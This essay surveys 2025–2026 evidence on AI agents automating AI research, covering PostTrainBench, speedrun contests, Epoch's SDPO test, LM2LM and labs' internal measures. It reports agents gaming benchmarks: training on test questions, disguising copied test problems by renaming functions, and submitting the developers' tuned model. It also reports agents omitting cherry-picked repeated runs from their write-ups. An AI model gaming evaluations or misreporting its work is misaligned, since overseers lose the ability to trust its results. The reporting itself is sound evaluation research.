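In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and would have taken almost 15 hours, but it hit a time limit when training was 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training. It then fixed an error caused by a missing file and trained once more on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 0% to 37.3%.

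The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their developers had tuned averaged 51.1%. The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' tuning gained fewer points.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
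| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

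The agent's work looks much less impressive next to the second column of scores, where putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raises the base models' average to 18.1%. The agent's remaining five-point lead comes entirely from function calling, in which the model has to write a correctly formatted request to a tool. Without that benchmark, the models trained by Opus 4.6 would score slightly below the prompted base models.

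Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. They averaged 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% overall only by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Reaching 50% would probably require distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

Agents did beat the developers on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but Google was building a general assistant while the agent was training for a single benchmark. The same agent also trained on the function-calling test questions in runs with three of the four base models, apparently because the public dataset labels those questions "train". A judge model checked for cheating and replaced the score of any run it flagged with the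 base model's score, but it may have missed some.

The agents all relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers and made little use of reinforcement learning. Only Claude agents used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, always after fine-tuning and with a simple reward for correct answers. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Ten hours on one chip may not leave enough time for much more, so these results provide little evidence about whether agents could improve reinforcement learning itself.

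In the extended tests, the judge flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions, which hid the problems' origin. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, each repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5 handed in the developers' tuned model after its own training failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API, but did so anyway about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed no violations.

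### Catching up with a known record

Agents have come closer to human results in contests with a clear score and well-explored ways to improve it. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues entered a system of agents in a public contest to post-train NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model to solve logic puzzles. On 1 June 2026, the agents' model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries, scoring 0.86, while the best human entry scored 0.87.

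The system worked in rounds:

1. Eight agents each started from the same training setup, which people had written and checked. One reran it unchanged to measure the noise, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change.
2. Another agent summarised the results and looked up the public leaderboard.
3. A coordinating agent rewrote the instructions for the next round, following fixed rules that it couldn't edit.

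| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents did much better on the internal test, mainly by training for its equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The coordinating agent then told the others to look for changes that would help on the leaderboard even if they lowered the internal score. The researchers call this a discovery because the system revised what it counted as evidence. That seems too generous, since the fixed rules already required the coordinating agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The episode is better evidence for the value of an outside check, like the held-out problems that reveal collapse under majority voting.

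The final score is also slightly less independent than it looks, because the system used the leaderboard as feedback in every round. It comes from one campaign on one contest. Still, the agents closed six-sevenths of the gap between the starting setup and the best human entry, working on a model far larger than those in PostTrainBench.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun in which the goal is to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set level of prediction error in as few training steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from a setup that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in nearly nine days, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting setup and the human record. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

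None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones got more out of them by running more careful experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique that way. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and removed old changes that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

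These results are best cases, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after about a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that stage, or 8% of the gap, so small differences in rank mean little. However, each claimed record had to pass a strict check that required eight training runs and would be passed by luck alone about once in a thousand tries.

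How much an agent can improve a training run depends heavily on the starting point. METR ran a similar test on a version of the speedrun that measures time, but its agents started from a setup whose training time people had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each agent could spend up to $10,000. Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models' apparent gains were noise. In Prime Intellect's test, which started from a much less optimised setup, Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8%. The two contests differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that agents are better at recovering known improvements than at adding to them.

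METR also estimated that volunteers took roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, to achieve a 1% improvement, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal improvement. It was between $0 and $3,300 for the six models, and an agent is better value than a person only below that budget. The estimated cost of the volunteers' work is very uncertain because it is based on two interviews and a language model's estimates.

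Even a large gain on the speedrun might not carry over to frontier training. METR points out that a change may help a 124-million-parameter model but not one with more than 100 billion parameters, and that pretraining is only one part of AI research.

### Finding a method that isn't in the textbook

Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with a training method that was new to them (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong post-training baseline. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of self-distillation from feedback. SDPO was already public, but neither model had seen the paper, and the agents couldn't search the internet.

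GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best result. With those repeats excluded and training time held about equal, it achieved 15%. The method also seems to have come from earlier work the agent had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both agents presented their results as better than they were. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Someone who relied on the write-ups would have credited both agents with gains that came from chance. A person would therefore have to check all their work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

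Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training didn't match its result either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build the method but gave up after several failed experiments. So besides lacking ideas, the agents struggled to make a known one work.

Like the speedrun, this test had a clear score, so a clear score isn't enough for an agent to succeed. The baseline was strong, and the agents had to find something that wasn't in their training data.

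A July 2026 test also removed the clear score. Researchers with two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote down the papers' main research questions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of API credit and computing power to answer them, and the researchers reviewed the agents' papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

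The two agents could read the literature, set up the hardware and run hundreds of experiments without help, but their judgment was poor. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that they proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them within a day because of tests on poor or artificial data. After that, they never fundamentally changed course. Their own automatic reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of the API budget unspent.

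Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but their complaints about weak experiments and unsupported conclusions don't depend on taste.

A larger study found a similar weakness. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 agents spent 12 weeks on research themes people had set, including post-training, and each typically led one study. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher than human preprints for rigour and clarity. But only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. The rigour scores may be too high, since reviews based only on the text missed errors that appeared when someone ran the code.

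### LM2LM: training a model to propose improvements

If agents lack research judgment, a developer could try to train it with reinforcement learning. The obvious reward for a proposed change is how much it improves a model, which is roughly how SEAL rewarded its self-edits. The obstacle is the cost of testing every proposal. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a modest run would need 25,600 proposals. Testing each on a 486-million-parameter model would take about 45 GPU-hours, for a total of more than a million GPU-hours and $16 million.

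Their method, LM2LM, replaces most of those tests with predictions:

1. The researchers run 100 real experiments, each of which trains a small language model from scratch with one change to its design or training.
2. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, reads about a task and some past results, then proposes changes.
3. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, sees the records of the real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help. The prediction, with adjustments that favour variety and penalise repeats, is the reward.
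4. At three points during training, the researchers carry out some of the proposals that the predictor rates highest, about 100 in total, and add the results to its records.

They then tested the proposals with real training runs on tasks they had kept out of the training. The gains below are reductions in prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, for models that write one token at a time.

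| Source of the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with 300 past experiments in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 past experiments in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% |

The whole process cost about $56,000. LM2LM also did best on text-diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once, and on a family of models the researchers had left out of training.

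The trained model beats GPT-6 Sol less consistently than its average suggests. When GPT-6 Sol had the 300 past experiments, LM2LM's proposals were better in only 51.7% of the test situations, so its higher average must come from a minority of situations with much larger gains. Those gains can still be valuable in research, where a developer keeps only the best result.

The policy became better at making proposals than the model that graded it, as in Simonds and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o as judge. It relied heavily on outside help, though, with GPT-6 Sol supplying the predictions, GPT-6 Astra turning the proposals into working code, and real experiments correcting the errors. LM2LM trains a model for only one part of research, deciding what to try next, and doesn't yet cover post-training or a complete research project.

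### When the predictor is wrong

A predictor can be right on average and still mislead training. Suppose that none of eight proposals would help, and that the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated proposal will have a predicted gain of about 1.4 on average. Reinforcement learning makes proposals like that one more common, so it favors those the predictor overrates.

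Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they never updated the predictor's records. Early in training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128 this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, so the reward was pushing the policy towards worse proposals. When they regularly updated the records from real runs, the predictor was still right 61% of the time.

In one case, the predictor expected that a change to the training algorithm would help NanoChat, one of the model families. The change did harm in a real run. Without updates, the share of NanoChat proposals that included it still grew from 30% to 79%. With updates, the first round of real tests exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

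It seems to matter which proposals get a real test. Testing the highest-rated ones led to an average gain of 17.06, compared with 10.84 for testing the same number at random. But a predictor that started with 100 extra random experiments and was never updated led to a gain of 14.76. There is no obvious reason for fresh random tests to do worse than old ones, so differences of a few points may partly be chance. The collapse in the predictor's accuracy is stronger evidence than these averages for testing the proposals it rates highest.

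### What the laboratories measure in their own work

The experiments above are public, but the most capable agents and the largest budgets are inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

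The success rate varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for serving models to users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that the rate was only 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests, which supply the problems and checks for reinforcement learning. It also reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved, so the figures don't measure the models alone.

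OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on post-training and safety credited people with all the key ideas. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led" under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by its own models. The company nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace.

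These two findings are compatible. If Claude's 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up some of the other work too, but people also have to supervise and correct the work it leads. Computing power also limits the speedup. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, even an agent that did everything else instantly could only double the project's speed.

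The amount of work agents do is an even less informative measure. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. OpenAI warned that more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

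### How strong the feedback loop is

For improvement to speed itself up, better models have to make research faster, and faster research has to produce better models. Suppose that one unit of improvement leads, through faster research, to a further $r$ units, which lead to $r^2$ more, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, the loop brings the total improvement to 1.25 times the original, and with $r = 0.5$, to twice the original. If $r$ stays at 1 or above, the sum has no limit. In reality, $r$ would fall over time if good ideas became harder to find or computing power ran short, and rise if agents took over more of the work.

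None of the figures above measures $r$ directly, but OpenAI's survey of 101 research employees gives a rough idea of the first half of the loop. The employees said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, a median of 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60% of a team with agents is worth a whole team without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and more productive staff don't speed up research by the same factor when experiments are limited by computing power.

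The second half of the loop should appear as faster gains in capability. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, and companies have also been adding computing power, so agents may account for only part of the difference or none of it.

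The case that the loop is strengthening rests more on the trend in agents' abilities. A direct test of recursion would have an old and a new model each train a successor with the same budget. PostTrainBench comes close to this, because every agent trains the same base models on the same hardware. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% by March 2026. Each agent was better than the last at training other models, but people did most of the work of building the agents, and much of the gain was in teaching models to format their answers. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. LM2LM adds that a model may be able to learn how to choose experiments, which agents do badly, from the results of past ones.

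However, agents have improved most at work that was already the easiest to check. If ideas, judgment and computing power limit the pace of research, automating the rest brings smaller and smaller benefits. Doubling agents' success rates could then have little effect on how quickly the next model improves.

It will be hard to tell at the time which view is right. METR notes that companies' accounts of how AI contributes to research favour successes, and that capability gains can be measured only once a new model has them. Crediting those gains to AI also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and additional computing power. A stronger feedback loop could therefore run for some time before outsiders could confirm it, and a rapid rise in scores could have other causes.
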